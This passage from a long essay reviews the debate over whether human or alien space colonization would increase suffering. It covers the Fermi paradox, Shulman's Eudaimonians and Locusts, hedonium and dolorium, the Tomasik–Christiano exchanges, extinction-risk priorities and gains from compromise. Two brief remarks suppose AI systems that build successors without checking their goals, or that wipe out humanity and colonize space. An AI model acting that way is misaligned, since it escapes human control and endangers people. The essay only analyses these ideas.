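Tomasik thought it hard to defend a probability above 75 percent. Aliens have had billions of years to spread, yet astronomers see no sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. One explanation is that Earth is rare, because life rarely begins or rarely becomes intelligent. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* rates this as very plausible in itself, and the table of beliefs gives it 67 percent. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg's summary of a paper he wrote with two colleagues, also supports it. They found a large probability of little or no alien life, even with the optimistic estimates in earlier research, once they properly accounted for the uncertainty in those estimates.

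The main argument for a higher number comes from anthropic reasoning, which treats one's own existence as evidence. On some versions, people should favour theories in which more observers have experiences like their own, and there would be more such observers if life started easily. Tomasik took this argument seriously, and in a February 2015 update to his essay on the paradox, he concluded that people should act roughly as if Earth were "pretty rare but not extremely rare".

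Later writers still disagreed about how likely aliens were to settle the space that humans could reach. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a post from 2025, quotes MacAskill's suggestion that one could reasonably give a 90 percent probability to aliens settling the same solar systems. He gave the same figure for another technological species evolving on Earth if humans died out. Ord answered that humans are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe they can affect.

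MacAskill's numbers would easily exceed Tomasik's first threshold. But MacAskill was describing a view on which the aliens' civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. If the two also contained similar amounts of suffering, humans would gain nothing by arriving first, even if aliens were certain to follow. A high *P* therefore strengthens the case for colonizing only if humans would do better than aliens with the same stars.

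### Would human control mean less suffering?

The score of −0.5 assumes that humane control halves the suffering. With *Q* still at 0.5 and every other kind of colonization still at −1, *P* would have to exceed 0.5 even if humane colonists caused no suffering, because of the even chance that someone or something else takes over. If humane colonists caused as much suffering as aliens, the threshold would be 1, and colonizing could never be better. If there were no aliens, humane colonists would have to prevent as much suffering elsewhere as a careless civilization causes, a score of +1, to break even.

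Tomasik wasn't confident that the halving was right. In the table on Reducing Suffering, he put the probability that human-controlled AI would cause less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI at only 52 percent. Humans might be kinder, but they also have more reasons to create minds like their own. This estimate doesn't directly contradict the calculation, which assumes for the sake of argument that humane values help. Still, anyone who accepts the estimate has little reason to use a number as favourable as −0.5.

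The comparison with aliens is even less certain. Tomasik had two reasons for thinking humans more compassionate than the average civilization: humans show more empathy than most animals on Earth, and people generally agree with the morals they grew up with. He noted that the first reason is limited because any species that builds spacecraft may need some of the same cooperative habits, so the average animal is the wrong comparison. The second explains why humans would prefer a human future but doesn't show that it would contain less suffering.

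In a passage that *Longtermist implications* quotes, Tomasik wrote that if another species replaced humans on Earth, the result might be kinder with a species like bonobos and crueller with one like chimpanzees. Knutsson had suggested to him that any species able to colonize space would have learned to cooperate, and so might be more peaceful than humans are now. Tomasik replied that it might keep order through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that didn't extend beyond its own group. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the same post quotes, pointed out in 2021 that there is only one potentially spacefaring species to study. Humanity's record includes growing concern for strangers and some animals, and also genocide and factory farming.

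### Can the outcomes share one scale?

The scores put suffering in very different minds on a single scale. An alien computer might contain states that are terrible for it but that humans wouldn't recognise as pain. Someone who counts only human-like suffering would score alien colonization close to 0, while someone who also counts such states might score it far below −1. Tomasik accepted that the comparison could go either way for this reason, and he said the calculation's many assumptions were a main source of his uncertainty about colonization.

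The timing and extent of alien colonization also matter. If aliens arrived a billion years after humans could have, they would have less time to use the same stars, so their colonization might count as −0.8 rather than −1 even if they were just as cruel. They might also colonize only part of the region. *P* is therefore better understood as the share of the suffering from a full alien colonization that would occur if humans did not colonize space, which could be well below the probability that some aliens eventually arrive.

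The calculation also gives a region without colonists a score of 0, as if nothing there suffered already. If the region contained suffering that humane colonists would end and aliens would ignore, Earth's colonization would look better. If humans and aliens both expanded, they might fight over the region, which would make colonizing look worse than the formula suggests. The formula is still useful for showing which disagreements matter, but its result isn't reliable because it depends on guesses about alien minds.

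### Choosing on behalf of similar civilizations

In March 2013 Tomasik also used decision theory to argue against colonization. If some alien civilizations reason much as humans do, a human decision to stay home is evidence that they will stay home too, even without any communication. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose an action based on what they would expect the world to be like if they took it, so this evidence is a reason to stay. Timeless decision theory has a similar implication, because under it people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way.

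The argument from correlated choices can also favour colonizing. If humans would stop cruel aliens, similar civilizations might do the same elsewhere. Tomasik answered that many civilizations could resemble humanity in staying home, but fewer would resemble it closely enough to both colonize the galaxy and stop cruelty there. He therefore thought that correlated choices strengthened the case against colonization more than the case for it.

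Tomasik later lost confidence in this argument. In the current essay, he mentions it only briefly and calls it "probably pretty weak", because the choices of civilizations on different planets are probably only slightly correlated. But its strength also depends on how many similar civilizations there are, which he did not estimate. If a decision on Earth lowered each one's chance of colonizing by one in a million, it would prevent 0.001 colonizations in expectation among 1,000 civilizations, which is trivial beside Earth's own. Among a billion civilizations, it would prevent 1,000.

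*Longtermist implications* uses the same kind of decision theory to reach a different conclusion. If people are in effect also choosing for exact copies of themselves elsewhere, their choices matter most in universes that contain many copies. Those universes probably also contain many other civilizations, so people should give more weight to the possibility that another civilization will colonize space. A later post in the series estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84 percent of the resources humans left behind. However, the series finds that most of those resources would not go to others if people count only what their own actions cause.

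If *P* is 0.84, Tomasik's first calculation favours colonizing, which scores −0.75 compared with −0.84 for not colonizing. His second calculation doesn't favour it if rogue AI scores −10, because *P* would then have to exceed about 0.955. The series also considers that all spacefaring civilizations might produce similar value from the same resources, in which case humans again gain nothing by going first.

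### Replies that reach a different sign

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argued for human survival by comparing human colonization with alien colonization. They grant that for someone who gives suffering overwhelming priority, colonizing an otherwise empty universe is bad, because it adds sentient beings. But they think colonization by anyone else would be worse. They imagine a pessimist called Ana who expects a human future to be bad and an alien one to be worse. If she scores them at −1 and −2, she should prefer human colonization once the chance of an alien future exceeds one half.

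Brauner and Grosse-Holz rank humans first because, they argue, the values people would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and human brains, so human descendants are more likely to share them. This is a good reason for people whose values are common among humans, but a weaker one for someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering, since most humans also like wildlife and want more life to exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people with unusual values have less to hope for from human descendants.

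They also argue that the universe may already be full of suffering that only a surviving civilization could relieve, perhaps in basic physics or somewhere nobody has thought of yet. They expect future people to act on values closer to ours than to their opposite, and so to improve whatever they find. On their rough estimate, colonization could well relieve more suffering than it adds, even from the viewpoint of someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering. This argument goes much further than Tomasik's remark about physical processes and is the most direct challenge to his 70 percent figure.

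The estimate assumes that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic projects as on projects with the opposite aims. If the ratio were 10 to 1 and everything else stayed the same, colonization would add more suffering than it relieved. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those ratios. "Altruistic" is also ambiguous, because a well-meant project to help aliens by greatly increasing their numbers could multiply suffering.

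*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends colonization against Phil Torres's argument that it would have terrible consequences. It agrees that any plan for humanity's future in space should take the risk of vast suffering into account, but it rejects Torres's "Hobbesian picture" of space and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there. That loss matters a great deal to anyone who counts happiness, but an estimate of total suffering doesn't include it.

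## Why did critics expect a mostly happy future?

Tomasik's 70 percent estimate left out happiness, which Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano argued should be central to the forecast. They accepted the pessimists' picture of settled galaxies and digital minds but disagreed about how the settlers would use the available energy.

Much of the disagreement was about competition. In December 2012 Tomasik wrote that if humanity survived, people would most likely be "outcompeted by Darwinian forces beyond our control". The economist Robin Hanson had described how this might happen in space. Rival colonists could burn the "cosmic commons", using up whole star systems to move slightly faster, and a civilization that stopped to make anyone happy would fall behind.

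### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman had argued against this in September 2012, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and their colonies contain little happiness, or even more misery than happiness.

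The Eudaimonians can keep up by expanding at nearly full speed and using their resources for happy lives only after they reach the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their only extra burden is the instruction to create those lives later.

Shulman estimated how much that instruction would slow a self-copying probe. The probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its data. The engines, shielding and factory equipment would weigh far more than the data storage. If they weigh a thousand times as much, the instruction adds about one part in a trillion to the total load. If speed falls in the same proportion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Light crosses that gap in less than four days. Chance differences in the distances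 between stars would matter more than this delay.

These figures are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the penalty were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light years behind, which is still a small distance in a race across billions of light years.

In an endless universe, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Even a penalty of one part in a trillion would add up to a lag of a trillion light years after a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts would have surrounded their rivals long before then. But the universe's expansion limits colonists to galaxies within a few billion light years, so colonization ends before the lag matters. If the two civilizations split the reachable universe evenly without waste, the result would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

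The Locusts would still burn resources behind the frontier. In Shulman's example, they dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. The Eudaimonians would copy such tactics early on, when a little extra speed could win many galaxies. Later, with less left to win, they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

Shulman also expected digital probes to keep their goals better than animals keep their genes, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a probe that goes by the majority gets that point wrong only about three times in a trillion.

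Hanson commented that the strategy could work for colonists who controlled much of the original frontier, but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Error correction protects goals from accidental changes but not from deliberate redesign. Tomasik now cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI that ruled Earth unopposed might fear competition from aliens. It might then rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals.

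The argument also works for other goals, since a civilization that wanted to fill the galaxy with wilderness or torture chambers could postpone its plans with just as little loss. Shulman gave a good reason to think that competition needn't eliminate colonists' values, but whether this makes the future better depends on what those values are.

### Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?

Six months earlier, Shulman had considered how much happiness a civilization could produce if it tried. His post "Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?", which EA Forum's *Hedonium* dates to 24 March 2012, introduced hedonium and dolorium and said that by default he expected them to be equally productive per joule.

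Many people can imagine pains much worse than any pleasure is good, which seems to count against expecting a mostly happy future. Shulman explained the difference by evolution: death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it. Suppose an animal can expect five more offspring if it survives, and one mating adds a tenth of an offspring on average. A deadly injury then matters 50 times as much as the mating, and natural selection might make the pain correspondingly stronger. An engineer designing a mind wouldn't have to copy that ratio, and Shulman saw "nothing problematic about the idea of much more intense pleasures".

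Shulman also appealed to the choices that people and animals make and to the amount of brain tissue involved in pleasure and pain. Knutsson objected to the undefined units and pointed out that Shulman was comparing amounts of pleasure and pain per joule, not their intensity. The most efficient pleasure might consist of a huge number of mild experiences, while the worst pain might still be far more intense than any pleasure. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the effort of inventing the hardware, which could be lower for pain.

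In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding objected that Shulman assumed symmetry without defending it. On some accounts, pleasure is only relief from craving, so nothing is better than complete contentment. Vinding mentions a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss but still denies that pleasure is a positive good. One person's report can't settle the matter, but it counts against the idea that only people who have missed the best pleasures doubt their value.

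Vinding's objection about competition seems stronger if Shulman's explanation is right. If intense pain helped animals because some of their losses were so large, it might also help artificial minds that face equally large losses. It is an open question whether designers could get the same behaviour without pain. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik says he remains very confused about it. Even if Pearce's gradients of bliss are possible, he doubts that "our robot descendants" would care enough to use them.

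### A little deliberate happiness

The optimists could expect more happiness than suffering even if a civilization spent most of its energy on other things. Hedonium would be designed to produce as much happiness as possible from each joule, while suffering in simulations or subroutines would be a side effect that nobody was trying to maximize.

Suppose a civilization spends 1 percent of its energy on hedonium and the other 99 percent on work that causes some suffering. If hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule as the work produces suffering, happiness exceeds suffering by about 10 to 1. If it produces a million times as much, the ratio is about 10,000 to 1. A classical utilitarian would welcome either future. Someone who gives suffering a million times as much weight as happiness would reject both. For them, the two would balance only if hedonium produced about 99 million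 times as much pleasure per joule as the work produces suffering.

If Shulman was right, however, deliberate cruelty would produce pain as efficiently as hedonium produces pleasure. A civilization that devoted a millionth as many resources to dolorium as to hedonium would produce a million times as much pleasure as pain from the two. A classical utilitarian would consider this a wonderful result, but for someone who thinks a unit of pain outweighs pleasure by a factor of a million, the dolorium would cancel all the hedonium.

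Hedonium is also a strange thing to hope for, and the figures for it can't simply be applied to a civilization of flourishing people. A commenter on the September post pointed out that the Eudaimonians' "rich, happy lives" would be harder to specify than hedonium and would probably use energy less efficiently. Another, evidently Pearce, thought it would be technically easier to convert the matter of distant galaxies directly into pleasure, though hardly anyone on Earth would agree to be converted.

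### Replies to the bad scenarios

In the comments on his post, Shulman discussed several dangers that are also on Tomasik's list. He assumed that minds descended from humans would be in charge.

One commenter feared that private digital utopias would include sadism, simulated wildlife and game characters who feel real pain. Shulman replied that people like to do good when it is cheap, and that they might buy hedonium to offset such suffering, as they now buy carbon offsets and as Catholics once bought indulgences. Even if most people didn't bother, a passionate minority could buy enough for everyone. He also expected existing trends against cruelty to continue, helped by technologies such as cultured meat. Entertainment could use "perfect actor" programs that enjoyed pretending to be in pain, so even if a simulated soldier had to be conscious to be convincing, it could be having a good time.

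Like Pearce's argument about the price of eggs, this one relies on kindness requiring almost no sacrifice. An offset doesn't help the characters who were hurt, and the energy it takes depends on the exchange rate, which is how many units of happiness are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Suppose hedonium produces 1,000 times as much happiness per unit of energy as a game produces suffering. A classical utilitarian, whose exchange rate is one, can then offset the game with a thousandth of the energy it uses. At an exchange rate of a million, the offset takes 1,000 times as much energy as the game.

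The same commenter worried that a probe that ran out of energy might feel as if it were starving. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if their control programs felt as bad as possible, he thought the happiness that followed would far outweigh their suffering. The commenter also feared that colonies would have to devote all their resources to defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large and that a threatened colony could at least use its energy quickly. The commenter finally conceded that they had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

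Wildlife suffering is the easiest case for an optimist to answer, because an Earth-like planet receives so little of its star's light. A civilization that used 1 percent of that light for hedonium would give it about 22 million times as much energy as reaches the planet. Even if hedonium produced only as much happiness per joule as the animals produced suffering, suffering would have to count more than 22 million times as much as happiness for wildlife alone to make that future bad.

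### What Tomasik accepted

On 8 December 2012, Shulman posted a long rebuttal of the scenario list on Felicifia, and Tomasik answered the same day. Tomasik wrote that he now thought it more likely that the future would be good by the standards of people who mind extreme suffering less than he does, though he still wasn't sure. But he said that most of Shulman's points made no difference to negative or negative-leaning utilitarians, because no surplus of happiness he thought plausible would satisfy them. He saw shaping the future as the only option for people with his values.

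Later changes to the essay are consistent with Shulman's influence, though they don't prove it. Tomasik had claimed that Darwinian forces would "most likely" win, but he later wrote more cautiously that the probability of human values being realized "may not be very large". He also revised his description of simulated learners, which felt only terror in the 2011 version, so that they feel pain "as well as pleasure". In the acknowledgements, he says that Shulman has often turned out to be right on factual and strategic questions.

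The two men's factual forecasts may not have differed much. In a later discussion, Tomasik accepted that expected happiness might be 2 to 50 times expected suffering if the two were weighed at the rates ordinary people use. He took an ordinary rate to be something like accepting a minute of medieval torture in exchange for a few days or weeks of good life, and called such rates "insane". For someone who asked for a thousand years (about 52,000 weeks) of good life for that minute instead of a week, happiness's advantage of 50 to 1 would become a disadvantage of about 1,000 to 1 if all the suffering were as bad as torture. Tomasik said that at his own rate the future was "almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation".

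### Christiano on patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gave two reasons for hope. The first was that people who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a world that suits them. The second was that altruists might use their influence to make the world good. He thought the second reason mattered more, and that altruists would gain influence over time.

Christiano argued that anyone with long-term goals has the same reasons to survive and gather resources, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Most people expect selfish values to win because evolution seems to reward them, but evolution has favoured selfish drives because animals don't plan far ahead and can't pass on their values reliably. Human organizations have a similar problem. As a foundation hires new staff, it slowly drifts towards the values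 of the people available. If machines made it possible to choose the next generation's values directly, Christiano thought selection would favour patience.

Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 4 percent a year. One spends 2 percent of the fortune each year and the other spends 1 percent, so their fortunes grow at about 2 and 3 percent. After 1,000 years, the one who spends less is about 17,000 times as rich. Christiano expected similar effects in population growth and politics, so that people who had cared about the distant future all along would eventually have the most influence.

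He guessed that people's long-term wishes mostly resemble the moral views they profess, and that people would agree more with each other after reflection. By his own standards, a future based on a compromise between everyone's long-term wishes might be 10 times worse than one based on his values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admitted that he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals.

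Christiano also thought altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 percent of resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure those populations are happy. He feared that without altruists, the future might hold machines that feel nothing, or minds that "crave survival but experience no joy".

A reader objected that human values might change before anyone could build machines that preserve them, and that machines with stable values might lose to messier but more efficient designs. Christiano conceded that he hadn't dealt with the transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance of handling it well was between 50 and 90 percent.

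Patience also helps anyone else with distant goals, including someone who wants to seed the galaxy with wildlife, so the prediction depends on Christiano's guess about what patient people want. Altruists who want as many happy people as possible may accept a great deal of suffering along the way, so they could create most of the value without preventing most of the suffering. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later critique, adds that people with good values might gain control and still fail. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

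Philosophers still disagree about both halves of the optimists' case. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) developed the idea that designed minds need not share human limits, and suggested that some could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) is less hopeful about reaching the best outcomes, and compares a mostly great future to a small, distant island that a ship could easily miss.

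### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a civilization keep its goals while it expands? | Tests of whether AI systems keep their goals when they design successors |
| Can minds work well with little or no pain? | Research on the brain, and on artificial agents once someone can tell which of them feel |
| Does pleasure cost as much energy as pain? | First a common unit, then measurements |
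| Will people pay to prevent suffering they never see? | Spending on animal welfare, sales of cultured meat, and laws that protect unpopular animals |
| What do people want for the distant future? | Surveys of the general public, including people who have had time to reflect |
| How much happiness outweighs a minute of burning? | No measurement can settle this, though experience might change someone's mind |
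| Can one mind's happiness make up for another's agony? | Moral argument |

Whether people will pay to prevent suffering they don't see is the easiest question to study now. If people switched to cultured meat as soon as it cost the same as slaughtered meat, that would support Shulman's view that people will choose kindness when it costs little. If many still refused, people might also be unwilling to spend even a small amount on hedonium.

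## Did these writers oppose human survival?

Shulman and Christiano expected a mostly happy future, so they had an obvious reason to want humanity to survive. Tomasik put the chance that colonization would increase suffering at about 70 percent, and he didn't believe any likely amount of happiness would make up for it. Readers could naturally infer that he wanted humanity to die out. Pearce had already accepted that there would be a duty to end the world if nothing else could end its suffering.

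In early 2013, Tomasik wrote in a Felicifia thread that, if he had to choose on the spot, he would press a button that would keep post-humans from colonizing the galaxy. But he didn't conclude that he should oppose the people working to prevent extinction. The button would affect only whether colonization happened, whereas preventing wars and pandemics also affects what kind of civilization does the colonizing.

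### Disasters that people survive

Most wars, pandemics and financial collapses would leave survivors, who might rebuild and eventually reach space. Tomasik feared that such a disaster would make the survivors more frightened, more tribal and less concerned about outsiders, and that their descendants would therefore treat simulated minds worse. Preventing disasters might thus reduce expected suffering even if it also made space colonization slightly more likely.

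His evidence was that the poorer, sicker and more chaotic societies of the past were also crueller. He admitted that it was a leap to infer from this how a spacefaring civilization would treat its simulations. Hardship might even make people care more about suffering, since many of the negative-leaning utilitarians he knew had lived through trauma or severe depression. But he guessed that people in a disaster are usually too busy saving themselves to do so. The argument also fails if competition ends up determining the future, because the survivors' values would then make little difference.

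Many people who worked on extinction risk assumed instead that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, with its long-term prospects much as before. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make AI safe. Tomasik agreed that recovery was likely but thought humanity's prospects might be worse afterwards.

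On 19 March 2013 he added a note at the top of the thread. He wrote that, after more reading, he was less convinced by his own argument and more worried that efforts to prevent extinction were causing an astronomical amount of suffering in expectation.

### The nuclear-winter calculation

The thread includes a worked example about preventing nuclear winter, the long global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. It uses five numbers:

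- −0.4 is the average value he gave colonization, with a bad outcome scored at −1 and a good one at +1.
- 0.004 is the chance that nuclear winter permanently halts technological progress.
- 0.16 is the chance of nuclear destruction that does great harm without halting progress, which Tomasik took to be 40 times as likely.
- 5% is how much less barbaric the future would be without that destruction.
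- 0.2 is the chance that humanity colonizes space.

He combined them as follows:

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

The first term is the harm done by rescuing a civilization that would otherwise have stalled and never left Earth. The second is the benefit of making the eventual colonists less cruel. Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers so that the two terms would cancel, though he thought each number plausible.

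The first term assumes that a rescued civilization is certain to colonize, while the second gives colonization a 20 percent chance. If the rescued civilization also has a 20 percent chance, the first term shrinks to −0.4 × 0.004 × 0.2 = −0.00032. A smaller mismatch is that the 5 percent is a share of −1, the value of a bad colonization, while the first term uses the average of −0.4.

| Version | Harm from rescuing a stalled civilization | Benefit from kinder colonists | Total |
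|---|---|---|---|
| As Tomasik wrote it | −0.0016 | +0.0016 | 0 |
| With a 20% chance of colonization in both terms | −0.00032 | +0.0016 | +0.00128 |
| With the average value of −0.4 in both terms as well | −0.00032 | +0.00064 | +0.00032 |

Once corrected, his own numbers favour preventing nuclear war. In the last version, the value of colonization and its probability appear in both terms, so neither affects the sign of the result. The sign depends on the number of survivable disasters for each one that ends progress, multiplied by the fraction by which each survivable disaster makes the future worse. Prevention reduces suffering if this product is more than 1, and here it is 40 × 0.05 = 2. With the 5 percent figure, prevention reduces suffering only if survivable disasters are more than 20 times as likely as ones that end progress.

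### Why Tomasik withdrew his support

Tomasik developed the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), where his main concern was war. States at war invest heavily in technology, take risks to get it first and stop trusting one another, as the history of nuclear weapons illustrates. He feared that they would rush to build advanced AI in the same way. He thought the result might be 10 to 1,000 percent worse than if they had gone slowly and worked together.

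That essay also reports median estimates from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, which readers can use to apply the 20-to-1 test to different dangers.

| Danger | Chance of killing over a million people | Chance of extinction | Survivable disasters per extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 0.05% | About 1,200 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 1% | 29 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% | 14 |
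| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 5% | 4 |

Natural pandemics and nuclear war pass the test, while the other two fail. The test is rough, because a civilization can stall permanently without dying out, and a disaster that kills a million people might hardly change humanity's values. If only disasters that kill more than a billion people count, the figure for nuclear war falls to 9, and only natural pandemics pass.

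Tomasik stopped supporting work to reduce extinction risks, except those from AI, for much the same reason. In a note dated 20 July 2015, he wrote that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, carry a substantial risk of extinction compared with their risk of merely causing chaos. He made an exception for AI because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space itself, so human extinction wouldn't prevent the suffering he feared.

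He had never been keen on shelters or space colonies meant to help humanity recover from a disaster, because they would not prevent the chaos but would keep people around to colonize space afterwards. Yet he also wrote that suffering reducers should never support a catastrophe, even if they were convinced that it would improve the far future, and should still help to prevent one when doing so took very few resources. So by 2015 he was unwilling to work against human survival, but he was also unwilling to work for it in general. Knutsson later argued for similar priorities, putting efforts to make the future less bad ahead of efforts to ensure that humanity survives.

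### Should negative utilitarians aim for extinction?

Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children, share much of Tomasik's outlook, and some hope that humanity will choose to die out. In an essay addressed to them on the website Reducing Suffering, he welcomed their concern about extreme suffering but argued that voluntary extinction would fail. Even if 99 percent of people stopped having children, the other 1 percent would pass on their genes and opinions. If that group doubled every 50 years, the population would return to its original size in about 330 years.

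Fewer people would also mean more wild animals. Tomasik estimated that a typical human prevents about 14 million insect-years of life each year, largely by taking over habitat. If each insect-year involves ten painful deaths, as he assumed, one American living for 79 years would spare about 11 billion insects from being born. These figures are very uncertain, and he thought the effects of colonization were far larger. Earth may support animals for another 800 million years, while a billion planets with sentient life for a trillion years would amount to more than a trillion times as many planet-years.

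Tomasik therefore still thought that humanity's effect on total suffering would probably be very bad. But human extinction might not stop life from Earth spreading into space. He estimated about a 10 percent chance that another species would evolve and colonize space instead.

Vinding's *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015) argued that negative utilitarians should not aim for extinction, because humanity has to engage with the world to minimize future suffering. An extinct humanity could not help wild animals or anyone else. But extinction would be worse only if surviving humans prevented more suffering than they caused, and Tomasik doubted that they would.

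The practical case against aiming for extinction doesn't depend on that forecast. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) pointed out that one advocate can make only a small difference, so what matters is the effect of that small difference. Persuading a few couples not to have children won't end humanity, but it may increase the number of wild animals, and it does little to prevent the worst futures. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such a simple campaign were also the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. Vinding suggested that antinatalists apply their arguments to wild animals instead, and he urged cooperation because conflict is one of the main ways the worst outcomes could come about.

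### Keeping the option open

Another argument for human survival was based on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Extinction is permanent, but a surviving civilization could study space colonization and stay home if colonization turned out to be bad, or go ahead if it found some new way to reduce suffering.

Tomasik replied that this assumes future people will do the right thing, whereas he expected them to do the wrong thing much of the time. The scores from his nuclear example show how much this assumption matters. Suppose future people learn whether colonization would be good (+1) or bad (−1) and colonize only if it is good. With a 30 percent chance that it is good, survival is worth +0.3, compared with 0 for extinction. If they colonize regardless, survival is worth −0.4. Survival breaks even with extinction if they hold back in about 57 percent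 of the bad cases.

Descendants who value happiness highly might learn that colonization would greatly increase suffering and go ahead anyway. They might also launch self-copying probes, which would be hard to recall, before they had finished thinking. The option-value argument is therefore strongest for people who expect their descendants to share their values, and Tomasik did not expect this. He granted that waiting might still be best for everyone if those who wanted to keep the option open made concessions to those who feared the result.

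### Why cooperate with colonizers?

His practical advice came to centre on such concessions. Most people don't share his ethics, and he thought stopping colonization would take extreme measures. If some people gave up the necessary technology, others would develop it and end up with most of the power. So he proposed a bargain in which suffering reducers would let others colonize space, and the colonizers would in return take stronger precautions against suffering.

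Suppose fighting colonization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 100 units of suffering, while cooperation has a 10 percent chance of persuading colonists to prevent 5 units. In expectation, fighting prevents 0.01 units and cooperation prevents 0.5. Cooperation also turns out well if Tomasik's forecast is wrong and colonization reduces suffering.

Tomasik also worried about reputation. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo, and the Unabomber's attacks gave critics a way to smear opponents of technology. Nearly everyone wants less suffering, and he didn't want the phrase "suffering reducers" to make people think of fanatics who hated humanity. Friendly relations had a drawback, though. In the Felicifia thread, he guessed that if his side brought four people into effective altruism, three might end up preferring the more hopeful side.

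His other reason came from game theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) describes two clubs that promote rival text editors at the same fair. Each club values a signup for its own editor at 1 and a signup for the other at −½. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 signups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and the other club none. If each club has one hour, the scores are as follows, with the first club's listed first.

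| | Second club helps organize | Second club works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| First club helps organize | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| First club works on its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each club scores 10 more by working on its own booth, whatever the other club does. But if both do so, each gets 7.5 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the selfish choice "defecting".

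Cooperation can score higher when the clubs meet repeatedly. Suppose one club defects at the first fair and the other never helps again. Over ten fairs, the defector scores 20 + 9 × 7.5 = 87.5, but it would have scored 100 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher here only if there are fewer than five fairs. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to defect against people who favour colonization, though they could stop cooperating for a time if they got nothing in return.

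### A bargain in numbers

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, explained how two groups with conflicting values could both benefit from a deal. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most habitats. The two groups are racing to build the first advanced AI, and the winner will control the future. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value for each is 50.

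Suppose the two sides agree to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. They also keep some of every species and build robot animals designed not to suffer. If the ecologists consider this outcome 60 percent as good as victory, each side scores 60 for certain. The two scores can add up to more than 100 because the groups care most about different things.

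Tomasik also considered groups of unequal strength. He assumed that if the welfarists get *A*, the most the ecologists can get is:

*E* = 100 − *A*² / 100

The ecologists lose very little with the first concessions to the welfarists, but they lose more with each later one. He chose a point on this curve using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting. The last row of the table applies the same method to a much weaker group.

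| Welfarists' chance of winning | Expected from fighting (welfarists, ecologists) | Compromise (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| 1% | 1, 99 | 6, 99.6 |

The weakest group gets about six times what it could expect from fighting, and the ecologists gain slightly too. This is encouraging for suffering reducers, who are few, but the result depends on the shape of the curve. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, neither could gain from a deal, and a dispute over whether to colonize at all comes close to that. There is more room for agreement about how to colonize, since many people who want to settle the galaxy don't particularly want to fill it with insects or painful algorithms.

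Some people would still rather fight. If someone thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole, so they would prefer a 50 percent chance of getting everything to a certain half. Tomasik thought such people were rare.

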